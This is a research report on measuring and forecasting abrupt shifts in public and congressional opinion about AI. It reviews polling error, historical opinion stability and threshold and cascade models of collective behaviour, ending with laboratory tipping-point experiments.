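# Forecasting abrupt shifts in public and legislative opinion about AI

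## What an abrupt shift is and how it is measured

An abrupt shift in opinion is a change in a repeated measure, such as a poll question or a count of votes, that is large and fast compared with that measure's past changes. Pollsters have put the same questions to national samples since the 1930s, which has produced a long record of such shifts on war, civil rights and public spending. The record on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them) is short. Some theories hold that opinion has tipping points, levels of support or pressure beyond which a group keeps moving on its own to a different stable state. Others attribute shifts mainly to outside events. Testing either kind of theory requires first establishing what moved, how far and how fast.

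Whether opinion has shifted abruptly can depend on what is measured, as the United States in the autumn of 2026 shows. The Reuters article *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* described AI as a significant campaign issue ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November. In the article's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 per cent of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Someone who predicted in 2025 that AI would take off as a political issue and someone who predicted that fear of AI would stay flat could both claim to have been right.

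### Four things that can move

Both could be right because "opinion" covers several quantities. A personal attitude is what a person tells a pollster in confidence that they think of an issue. Pollsters measure it by periodically asking a new sample the same question, with the same answer options, and comparing the percentages. The 62 per cent figure measures personal attitudes.

A perceived norm is what a person believes most others think or accept. People can be badly wrong about this, and their belief can change even when attitudes don't, for instance when supporters of a policy learn how many of their neighbours agree with them. Perceived norms matter most where there is preference falsification, which means publicly misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. To measure a perceived norm, researchers have to ask survey respondents about other people ("what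 share of the country do you think supports this?") and compare the average guess with the true share. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that climate researchers already track actual and perceived support for climate action separately, and suggest similar work on AI.

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Surveys usually measure it by asking respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. Most people name only one or two, so AI can fall on this measure because a war has broken out, even if nobody's view of AI has changed. People can also be very worried about an issue that has low salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper meant to help campaigners mobilise the public, cites polls in which about 60 per cent of people worried about losing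 control of AI. But in the paper's own survey of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. An issue can therefore enter an election campaign because its salience has risen, even if opinions about it haven't changed.

Lawmakers take positions in public or by vote, and in the US Congress two records of these positions are easy to count. Co-sponsorship is a member's public signature on a colleague's bill, and a roll call is a vote in which the clerk records each member by name. Neither record is a sample, so neither has sampling error. Co-sponsoring a bill takes little effort and commits a member to little. Roll calls are more meaningful, but they happen only when the leadership schedules them, so opinion in a chamber can shift for a year without appearing in the votes. The two records can also conflict.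 *When Legislators Change Their Minds* (2026) uses House roll calls from 1990 to 2024 to study members who reversed themselves on foreign-policy bills they had first endorsed. A list of co-sponsors is therefore a poor substitute for a vote count, and a change in either record may come from an election that replaced members rather than from members changing their minds.

### Telling a shift from noise

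Suppose a pollster questions *n* people drawn at random from a population in which a share *p* holds some view. The share in the sample will differ from *p* by chance. The typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 1,000, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, which gives the usual margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 points.

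A comparison of two polls has luck in it twice. For independent samples the squared standard errors add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.0224,

and 1.96 times that is 0.0438. Two polls of 1,000 people, both near 50 per cent, must therefore differ by about 4.4 points before one can tell them apart at the 95 per cent level. People often hold the difference against the single poll's 3.1 points instead, and see changes that are not there.

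The figure falls to 2.6 points where only about 10 per cent hold the view, and to 3.1 points near an even split if both samples have 2,000 people. It rises when the pollster weights the answers to match the population by characteristics such as age and education, because a weighted sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians call the resulting inflation of the variance the design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, the 4.4 points become 5.4. At the 95 per cent level, one comparison in twenty will still show a change by chance when opinion has not moved. A questionnaire that repeats forty items will therefore show two false changes on average, and news headlines tend to feature these.

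The Straits Times, in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 39 per cent judged AI's effect on society to be negative. That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. If the August sample was about as large, the figures would have to differ by about 3.8 points to rule out sampling error, so the rise may be real, but these two polls are not enough to establish it. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *對AI疑慮升高？*, gives the October poll's sample as 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. Some 57 per cent of voters said that the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes, up from 49 per cent in August 2025. That rise is too large to be explained by sampling error, even if the earlier poll had only 1,000 respondents, but it was fairly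 slow, taking place over fourteen months.

All of this assumes that the two polls measured the same thing, and often they did not. Differences in wording distort the comparison most. In that September poll, 39 per cent called AI's impact negative, 11 per cent called it positive, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. A few weeks later, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hardly anyone in the second poll ended up without an opinion, so people who had been undecided in the first now counted on one side or the other. This is a much likelier explanation for the 18-point difference in negative answers than a jump in opinion within weeks. The same poll found that 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction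 from AI, about half of the 62 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same month who said AI *could* get out of control and endanger humankind. The two results are compatible because plenty of people think something could happen without rating the risk as high.

A change in the population surveyed is easier to miss. In Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, from May 2023, the 61 per cent is a share of all adults, while the 62 per cent of October 2026 is a share of registered voters, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Registered voters made up only 78 per cent of the adults in the later sample. If the remaining 22 per cent were ten points less worried, the figure for all adults would be about 60. The effect is small here, but it would be larger on any question where registered and unregistered people disagree more. Switching pollsters also introduces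 differences, because companies recruit respondents and treat "don't know" answers differently.

Even when the same organisation repeats a question word for word, the answers can change without a change in opinion. The question's position in the questionnaire affects the answers, because earlier questions influence what people are thinking about. Its meaning can also change. People asked whether the government spends "too much" on defence are judging current spending, so their answers will change when the budget does, even if they want the same amount spent as before. "Is the government doing enough about AI?" has the same problem. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the meaning of the term "AI" is also unstable, and they count the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on AI opinion.

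### How rare abrupt shifts are

The standard evidence on how often opinion jumps comes from the American political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, whose 1992 book *The Rational Public* drew on half a century of national polls. From more than ten thousand policy questions, they selected the 1,128 that pollsters had repeated with identical wording. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro 1988) reports that on 58 per cent of these questions opinion never moved by 6 points or more, the smallest change they counted as real. The other questions produced 556 significant changes, 44 per cent of which were smaller than 10 points.

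| Size of change (percentage points) | Number of changes | Share of all 556 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 125 | 22% |
| 8–9 | 117 | 21% |
| 10–14 | 162 | 29% |
| 15–19 | 79 | 14% |
| 20–29 | 53 | 10% |
| 30 or more | 20 | 4% |

The table leaves out speed, and many of the larger changes took years. Page and Shapiro (2001), in *Le public rationnel et la démocratie*, the French translation of a 1993 summary, call a change abrupt if opinion moves at a rate of more than 10 points a year. By that definition, 58 per cent of the foreign policy changes (roughly 150) and 27 per cent of the domestic policy changes (roughly 80) were abrupt. Because the definition uses a rate, it includes a move of 6 points in three months, so the number of changes that reached a full 10 points within a year must be smaller.

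The Vietnam War is one of the clearest cases. In late February 1968, just after the Tet offensive, 73 per cent of Americans with an opinion called themselves "hawks". By early April, 51 per cent did, a fall of 22 points. Such quick reversals were uncommon. Opinion moved significantly one way and then back on 18 per cent of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal a reversal, and most of those were questions of the "too much" type, whose meaning had changed.

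Individuals are far less steady than this, and many give different answers when asked the same question twice. Page and Shapiro argue that opinion stays steady in aggregate because, when people waver independently, those moving towards "yes" roughly cancel out those moving towards "no". A large shift in the total therefore requires many people to move in the same direction at about the same time, either because something reached all of them at once or because they influenced each other.

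Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects to the 58 per cent figure because a flat 6-point cut-off ignores the true sample sizes and distributions of many of the surveys, and an exact test would find some smaller changes significant. This is a fair criticism of the claim that most opinion does not change, but it hardly affects the count of abrupt shifts, since the changes that the cut-off missed were small. Page and Shapiro acknowledge a bias in the other direction. Pollsters are more likely to repeat a question when they expect the answer to have changed, so the collection probably overstates movement. *The Rational Public?*, a Canadian test of the argument, covered 1941 to 2001 and found opinion there about as stable as in the United States. It interprets this stability less favourably, as a sign of complacency as much as of good sense.

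The General Social Survey provides a separate check. It has interviewed samples of American adults since 1972, mostly with unchanged wording. In 1994, Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* searched about 2,600 intervals between readings for moves of at least 10 points in one year or 15 in two. It found 36, or 1.4 per cent. The largest was a 27-point rise in confidence in the military between 1990 and 1991, around the Gulf War. Smith attributed 14 of the 36 mainly to events and 10 to measurement. For example, confidence in education appeared to shift by about 18 points between 1974 and 1975 because the context of the question changed. Without those 10, about one interval in a hundred contains a fast, large change in opinion. Ordinary movement is much slower. Where opinion followed a steady trend, it moved by an average of 1.1 points a year.

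### The working mark

In this report, a shift in polls counts as abrupt if opinion changes by at least 10 percentage points within a year. That is more than twice the change that sampling error could plausibly produce between two polls of 1,000 people. At the average rate in Smith's trends, opinion would take about nine years to move that far. The threshold is still arbitrary, because a 9-point change is not a different kind of event from a 10-point one.

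A single change that crosses the threshold is not enough to establish an abrupt shift. Support for desegregating social clubs rose in the General Social Survey from 55.7 per cent in 1985 to 65.7 per cent in 1986, exactly 10 points. Smith fitted a trend to the data from 1977 to 1991, which put support at 57.4 per cent in 1985 and 59.3 per cent in 1986. Support had been rising steadily, and a low reading followed by a high one made the rise look abrupt. A third reading is usually more useful than a larger sample for telling an abrupt shift from a steady trend.

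Comparing a change with the measure's own history matters because some series are always volatile. Smith counts the "most important problem" question among the most volatile in survey research, along with presidential popularity and consumer confidence, so a 10-point change there is weaker evidence of anything unusual than a 10-point change on a policy question. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, finds that opinion on most of the issues it covers cycles with changes in which party holds power, so a forecaster who knows the election calendar should expect those swings. No fixed number of points makes sense for lawmakers. Forecasters have to compare votes and sponsorship with those on similar earlier bills in the same chamber, at the same stage of the session, because bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress and the count of co-sponsors restarts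 at zero.

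## How threshold models produce sudden change

Threshold models explain shifts in groups whose members influence each other. A person's threshold is the share of others who must act or speak before that person does the same. A threshold model derives a group's behaviour from the distribution of its members' thresholds. The main result is that a small change in this distribution can greatly change what the group does, even if hardly anyone's views have changed.

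### Granovetter's model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard threshold model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), adapting an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. The model covers choices between two options when the advantages and drawbacks of each depend on how many other people choose it. His running example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. An "instigator" has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Someone with a threshold of 80 per cent waits until 80 per cent of the crowd has joined, and a threshold of 100 per cent means the person will never join. A threshold reflects everything that affects the choice, including beliefs, temperament and what the person has to lose, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. Granovetter applies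 the same reasoning to strikes, voting, the adoption of contraception and walking out of boring lectures.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. If a share *r*(*t*) of the crowd is rioting at step *t*, the rioters at the next step are the people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*(*t*):

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

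We start from zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the number stops changing at an equilibrium, where *r* = *F*(*r*). At that point, everyone whose threshold has been met has joined, and nobody else wants to.

Granovetter's first example is a crowd of 100 people, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

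That example depends on a gap at one exact spot, but his second produces a sudden jump without one. The thresholds of 100 people follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 25, and he varies only the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that mean. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually rises to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. If the spread keeps growing, the number slowly declines towards 50, because half the crowd ends up with thresholds below zero and half with thresholds above 100.

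Running the formula with standard deviations of 12 and 13 shows how the difference develops. The results include fractions because the calculation treats the crowd as a smooth distribution.

| Step | Rioters, standard deviation 12 | Rioters, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 44.9 |
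| 11 | 4.0 | 93.7 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 100 |

The average threshold is 25 in both crowds. A slightly wider spread puts a few more people at the low end, and they are enough to bring in the next group. In the second crowd, growth slows over the first four steps, and fewer than ten people are rioting after half of the steps. Someone watching only the totals would have little reason at that point to expect everyone to join.

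### Stable and unstable equilibria

With a standard deviation of 12, the formula has three solutions, at about 4, 8.6 and 100 rioters. The first and last are stable. If an accident raises the number from 4 to 7, only 6.7 people have thresholds that low, so participation drifts back to 4. If it rises to 10, then 10.6 people have thresholds that low, and participation keeps rising to 100. The solution at 8.6 is the tipping point, an unstable equilibrium where the crowd would stay if undisturbed but which it would leave after the slightest change in either direction. On a graph of *F*, stable equilibria lie where the curve crosses the diagonal line *F*(*x*) = *x* from above, and unstable ones where it crosses from below.

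The basic version doesn't allow for people leaving. If they do leave once participation drops below their threshold, the same formula describes a riot's collapse, but the riot collapses under different conditions from those that started it. Suppose the crowd with a standard deviation of 13 has reached 100 rioters, and something narrows the spread back to 12. The riot continues even though its cause has been reversed, because 100 is also a stable equilibrium at 12. To end it, the police would have to get the number of rioters below 8.6, or something would have to make people much more reluctant. With the standard deviation at 12, lowering the mean threshold from 25 to 24.6 is enough to set off the cascade, but the mean then has to rise above 75 before participation collapses. Physicists call this dependence on the direction of change hysteresis. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability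 Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to experiments with magnetised iron.

Granovetter showed that his first example is fragile. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, 37 per cent of crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half of the crowds therefore produce no rioters or only one, although everyone would riot if the whole city gathered. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, drew random crowds of 100 from the second example, with the standard deviation at the critical 12.2. About a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation, and the others failed.

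They then dropped the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In this version, people occasionally join too early or fail to join when their threshold has been met, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. Nearly all the crowds of 100 then reached full participation within 25 steps, because people who joined by mistake filled gaps between thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 reached it within ten steps, while groups of ten stayed erratic. The borderline moved to crowds with less interest in taking part, where a few accidental joiners sometimes started a cascade. So one person's threshold can decide the outcome in a small group such as a committee, but in a national public of millions the outcome depends on the overall shape of the distribution and the number of people near its low end.

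The model also does not explain sudden changes in which people respond to the same event rather than to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain, and almost nobody is waiting for anybody else. He accepts that the model is in effect falsified where nearly all thresholds are 0 or 100 per cent. A jump in a poll after a disaster may likewise come from people reacting to the disaster independently, and the size of the jump is not enough to tell whether it does.

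### When people hide what they want

A threshold concerns what people do, which may differ from what they believe. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law but joined in because they would have lost status by holding back. He also notes that a group can be stuck because those who have already acted keep quiet about it, so others don't know that their own thresholds have been passed. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), builds a theory of revolution on preference falsification of this kind.

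In Kuran's model, a government stands at 0 on a political scale and an opposition at 1. Each person has a private preference between them, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, but must publicly side with one or the other. People ignore their own effect on who governs, because it is negligible, and choose a side based on reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because supporters of a side reward each other, and the rewards grow with the side's share of public support. Integrity matters because misrepresenting oneself is unpleasant, and more so the further the public stance is from the private preference. Someone who strongly favours the opposition will therefore declare for it while it still looks small, and someone lukewarm will wait until it looks large.

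What people react to is the support they *expect* the opposition to have. Each expectation produces an actual level of public support, people revise their expectations, and the process continues until the two match. This is Granovetter's loop with expectations added. Kuran also weights people by influence, so that an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. In his starting case, if people expected the opposition to have 70 per cent support, only 20 per cent would actually declare for it. Expectations would then fall, and the process would end at zero. He then changes the conditions one at a time:

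| Change made, each added to the last | Opposition's public support | Tipping point | Support after a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0% | none | none |
| Private views move towards the opposition | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Opposition gets better at rewarding supporters | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Private views move further | 0% | 15% | 100% |

Public support for the opposition is zero in every row. By the last row, a fifth of the population, by weight, is privately at the opposition's end of the scale, and a cascade to unanimity would start if people expected the opposition to have just over 15 per cent support. Any event that convinces people that many others share their hidden view can start the cascade, and public opinion then jumps while private opinion stays the same. A further improvement in the opposition's rewards could also start it, by making it too hard for the opposition's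 keenest sympathisers to stay silent. But when Kuran gives the opposition much better rewards and leaves private views as they were in the starting case, its support rises only from zero to 5 per cent.

Kuran concludes that a change in private views can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. This conclusion assumes, as his examples do, that even the most committed opponent of the government stays silent if everyone else does. If some people would speak out alone, as Granovetter's instigators do, a change in private views would increase their number and could start the cascade by itself. Kuran's conclusion is therefore most plausible where speaking out first is very risky, as it was under the Shah of Iran, whose fall in 1979 is his main case. It is less plausible where dissent carries little risk.

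A 1991 article by Kuran applied the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, retells that article with a country of ten people, one of whom will protest if one other person does, another if two others do, and so on. Nobody protests, and this is stable, until something leads one person to protest and the others can follow in turn. Kuran argues that such changes surprise even their leaders, because people had been hiding the evidence that a change was coming.

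### Cascades on networks

The examples so far assume that everyone can see how many people have joined. Most people know mainly what their friends, colleagues and neighbours are doing, and Granovetter shows how this can change a decision. In a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting, someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would normally stay out. But if they know 20 of the others, 15 of whom are rioting, and give friends twice the weight of strangers, the share they perceive is (2 × 15 + 33)/(2 × 20 + 80) = 63/120, or 52.5 per cent, and they join. Friendships can also stop a riot. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 riots in full if everyone watches everyone. When Granovetter's group added friendships to simulations of this crowd, the most common outcome in most conditions was a single rioter.

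The sociologist Duncan Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied large, sparse networks in which each person acts when the share of their contacts who are acting reaches that person's threshold. He asked when action by one person or a very small group can spread to a large part of the network.

If everyone's threshold is one fifth, a person with five or fewer contacts will act as soon as one of them does. Such people are called vulnerable. A person with six contacts needs two of them to act first. Few people are active at the beginning, so hardly anyone has two active contacts, and the action can pass only through vulnerable people. It spreads if each newly active person activates more than one other on average.

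To calculate that average, let *p*ₖ be the share of people with *k* contacts and *z* the average number of contacts. A link chosen at random leads to someone with *k* contacts with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*, because well-connected people sit at the end of more links. If that person is vulnerable, they can pass the action along their other *k* − 1 links. The condition for a large cascade is therefore

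Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*p*ₖ / *z* > 1,

where the sum includes only vulnerable people, here those with *k* up to 5.

In a network with random links, the left-hand side is 0.89 if people average 0.9 contacts, 1.94 if they average three, and 0.34 if they average eight. Large cascades are possible only between about 1 and 5.7 contacts. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for the action to spread. Above it, the action can reach almost everyone, but one active friend among eight is too small a share to persuade anybody. More communication can therefore make a population harder to tip, provided people respond to the share of their contacts who are active rather than the number.

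Even inside the range, most small starts die out because the first person often has no link to the main cluster of vulnerable people. *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures* (Watts, 2000), an earlier version of the work, describes the cascades as very rare but very large. The derivation assumes that a person's contacts seldom know each other. In real friendship groups they often do, so the exact limits of 1 and 5.7 should not be applied to a real population.

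Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, combine the network with a correction to Granovetter. They object that with the usual bell-shaped distributions his model predicts that either almost nobody or the whole population will act, while in reality some people never will. They divide a population of *N* into *A* people who certainly act, *C* who might, and the rest who never do, which changes the formula for the number acting to

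*R*(*t* + 1) = *A* + *C* · *F*(*R*(*t*)).

In one set of simulations, 56 per cent of the population was willing in principle to act. When these people needed just over 20 per cent of their neighbours to act first, a committed group of about 5 per cent was enough to bring in nearly all of the 56 per cent. When they needed half of their neighbours to act first, no committed group produced a cascade. When the whole population was willing, cascades occurred at a threshold of half but not at 80 per cent. The size of the minority that can tip a population therefore depends on how many people are willing to act and how many of their neighbours must act first, so no single percentage will hold for every issue.

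### Smooth or abrupt, depending on imitation

Granovetter, Kuran and Watts all explain how a jump can happen. But most opinion changes slowly, and a useful theory has to cover the slow changes too. The physicists Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, do this with the random-field Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms each point up or down. Each person chooses yes or no (+1 or −1), and three influences add up. There is a personal leaning *a*, which differs between people, an outside influence *E*, which is the same for everyone and changes slowly (a falling price, say, or accumulating news), and the average choice *O* of everyone else, multiplied by the strength of imitation *J*. A person chooses yes when

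*a* + *E* + *J* · *O* > 0.

Without imitation, average opinion simply follows the distribution of leanings as *E* rises. If leanings vary smoothly, so does opinion. With imitation, each person who switches to yes raises *O* and brings others closer to switching. If *p* is the density of people who are just about to switch, average opinion rises with *E* at the rate

2*p* / (1 − 2*pJ*).

The numerator is the rate without imitation, and the denominator determines how much imitation multiplies it. When 2*pJ* is 0.5, opinion moves twice as fast as it would without imitation, and when it is 0.9, ten times as fast. At 1 the rate becomes infinite, and above 1 opinion jumps even though the outside influence changes smoothly. If leanings follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, jumps occur once *J* exceeds about 1.25*σ*. Opinion then also shows hysteresis, meaning that *E* has to fall well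 below the level that caused the jump before opinion jumps back.

The critical value rises with *σ*, so a more diverse population is less prone to sudden swings. In Granovetter's second example, more diversity set off the riot because the wider spread of thresholds supplied the missing instigators, but a much wider spread would remove the possibility of a jump altogether. His curve can cross the diagonal three times only if it is somewhere steeper than the diagonal. If thresholds follow a bell curve on his scale of 0 to 100, that requires a standard deviation below about 40. In a more varied crowd, participation rises and falls gradually however the average threshold moves. Krueger and colleagues describe the same pattern in a physical model with the same structure as Granovetter's, a bundle of fibres under a growing load. The bundle can snap without warning when all the fibres are equally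 strong, but the damage builds up gradually when their strengths vary widely.

Michard and Bouchaud derive a prediction that does not depend on knowing anyone's leanings. The speed of change, plotted over time, forms a peak with height *h* and width *w*. Without imitation, a change of a given total size that takes an eighth of the time must be eight times as fast, so *h* is proportional to 1/*w*. Close to the critical strength of imitation, *h* is instead proportional to *w*<sup>−2/3</sup>. A peak an eighth as wide is then only four times as high, because more of the change takes place in the long tails on either side.

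They looked for this in four sets of data. The first was the fall in birth rates in twelve European countries between 1950 and 2000. They rescaled each country's decline to the same total, calculated the yearly changes, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to measure the peak. West Germany had a high, narrow peak and Portugal a low, broad one. The second set was the spread of mobile phones in Europe in the 1990s, and the third was applause dying away at the end of concerts. The abstract gives exponents of about 0.62 for births, 0.71 for phones and 0.64 for applause. The section on births gives a different figure, 0.71 ± 0.11, but both values are close to 2/3 and well below 1. Some of the applause stopped all at once, with a peak of zero width, as the model predicts for very strong imitation. The fourth set, on crime in US states, was inconclusive because the peaks varied too little between states.

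The results support the model but are far from proving it. Twelve countries is a small sample, and the measured heights and widths typically have errors of about 20 per cent. The model also predicts how opinion responds to the outside influence, while the data show how behaviour changed over time. The two are interchangeable only if the outside influence changed at a similar speed everywhere, and access to contraception and higher education almost certainly did not. Of the three cases, applause provides the best evidence because it comes close to a controlled experiment, with one audience in one room and no news arriving from outside, but it is also the furthest from political opinion.

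### What the models need and what they describe

| Model | What a forecaster must know | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Granovetter | How thresholds are distributed | Visible behaviour, including lawmakers' public positions |
| Kuran | Private views, the rewards for each side, and what people expect others to say | Public statements and perceived norms, with personal attitudes fixed |
| Watts | Thresholds and the number of contacts people have | Behaviour that spreads between contacts |
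| Michard and Bouchaud | How varied leanings are, how strong imitation is, and how the outside influence is changing | Any yes-or-no choice, including personal attitudes where people imitate each other |

An ordinary poll records which side a person is on, but not how many others would have to change sides before that person would. Granovetter suggests inferring thresholds from the order in which people joined something similar in the past. He reports a test by David Dozier, who had the dates on which women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to relate thresholds to the women's characteristics, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Even the good results are open to doubt,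 because researchers could not have measured some of the characteristics in advance.

Of the four kinds of shift, these models fit salience worst, because people rank many problems rather than choose between two options. The models fit personal attitudes only if people adopt each other's views, as Michard and Bouchaud assume. In Kuran's model, personal attitudes don't change at all, so the results of a confidential poll could stay flat while a cascade transformed what people said in public. Only questions about perceived norms, or about what respondents would say openly, could detect the cascade.

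Threshold models fit lawmakers' positions best. A member either co-sponsors a bill or doesn't, and can see who has already signed. Each signature is dated, so an analyst can reconstruct the order in which members joined. A chamber of 100 or 435 members is also small enough for the absence of a few early movers to matter. Votes are harder to model this way because the chamber's rules add their own thresholds, such as the majority a bill needs to pass.

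## Whether a tipping point can be predicted

Threshold models show how a group can shift abruptly, but a forecaster also needs to know how close the group is to shifting. That depends on the people who have not yet changed their position, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about them. Kuran argues that these people conceal what a forecaster needs to know. Experiments with an online music market suggest that the outcome can be unpredictable even when researchers know what people like. But two research teams set up small societies in the laboratory, calculated where each one's tipping point should be, and mostly predicted the outcomes correctly.

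### Hidden preferences and hindsight

In August 1978, five months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. Kuran attributes both the surprise and the later feeling that the revolution was inevitable to preference falsification. The revolution is a surprise because people hide their opposition until a minor event sets off a cascade. Once the government has fallen, they talk freely about their grievances, and some who had been content have good reason to claim they never were. Historians then have plenty of evidence that the revolution was coming, but no one could have collected much of it beforehand.

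Kuran's 1991 article on Eastern Europe cites a survey that the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, took a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. In it, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and 5 per cent said they had expected it. People tend to overstate how much they foresaw, so the true share who expected it was probably no higher.

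Kuran (1995) argues in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions will continue to surprise people because private preferences and thresholds will remain hard to observe. An analyst may be able to tell that a government is vulnerable, but not when it will fall. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he extends the argument to democracies with regular polls, listing the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's 2016 victory alongside the Russian Revolution. Lenin was still telling audiences a few weeks before that revolution began that he would never see it.

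The two recent cases are weaker evidence. Both votes were close, so a polling error of a few points was enough to produce a surprise without any jump in opinion. The American Association for Public Opinion Research reviewed the 2016 polls and attributed much of the error to voters who decided late and to state polls that included too many college graduates. It found little sign that Trump's supporters had lied to pollsters. Kuran's list also contains only surprises. Judging whether hidden preferences make change unforeseeable would also require counting the changes that people foresaw and the uprisings they expected that never came.

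*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that people can share good reasons to abandon a norm and still follow it, because moving first would leave them worse off. Even if no one in such a group concealed their preferences, a forecaster would still have to guess who would go first.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how far social influence makes outcomes unpredictable in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab study. They set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to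 that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and began with zero downloads.

The eight worlds would have produced similar charts if quality alone determined success. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between pairs of worlds, and found it was higher where people could see the download counts. Unpredictability rose further in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th among the visitors who chose independently, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

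This is a different problem from Kuran's, because the independent group had already shown the researchers what people liked, and nobody had a reason to hide their taste. Outcomes varied because a few early downloads, made more or less by chance, influenced later visitors. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so a forecaster could have made useful predictions about those songs.

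Choosing among 48 unfamiliar songs resembles the competition between issues for public attention, so the study is more relevant to forecasting how much attention AI gets than to forecasting changes in attitudes people already hold firmly. Chance can also make large groups more predictable, as occasional individual mistakes did in simulations by Macy and Evtushenko.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

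Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, people working for them who kept pushing a different name.

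In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and all five kept the old name. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants on average were using the new one. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the participants ended up using the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between keeping the old name and adopting the new one.

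The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. One person in a group of 24 is about 4 percentage points, so an experiment with groups this small could hardly have located the tipping point more precisely. In the researchers' model, each person remembers a number of recent encounters and picks the name that would have worked best in them. With a memory of about 12 encounters, the length the researchers estimated from the participants' behaviour, large simulated populations tip at 24.3 per cent. Shorter memories lower that figure and very long ones raise it, though it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value. Earlier work had proposed figures from 10 to 40 per cent.

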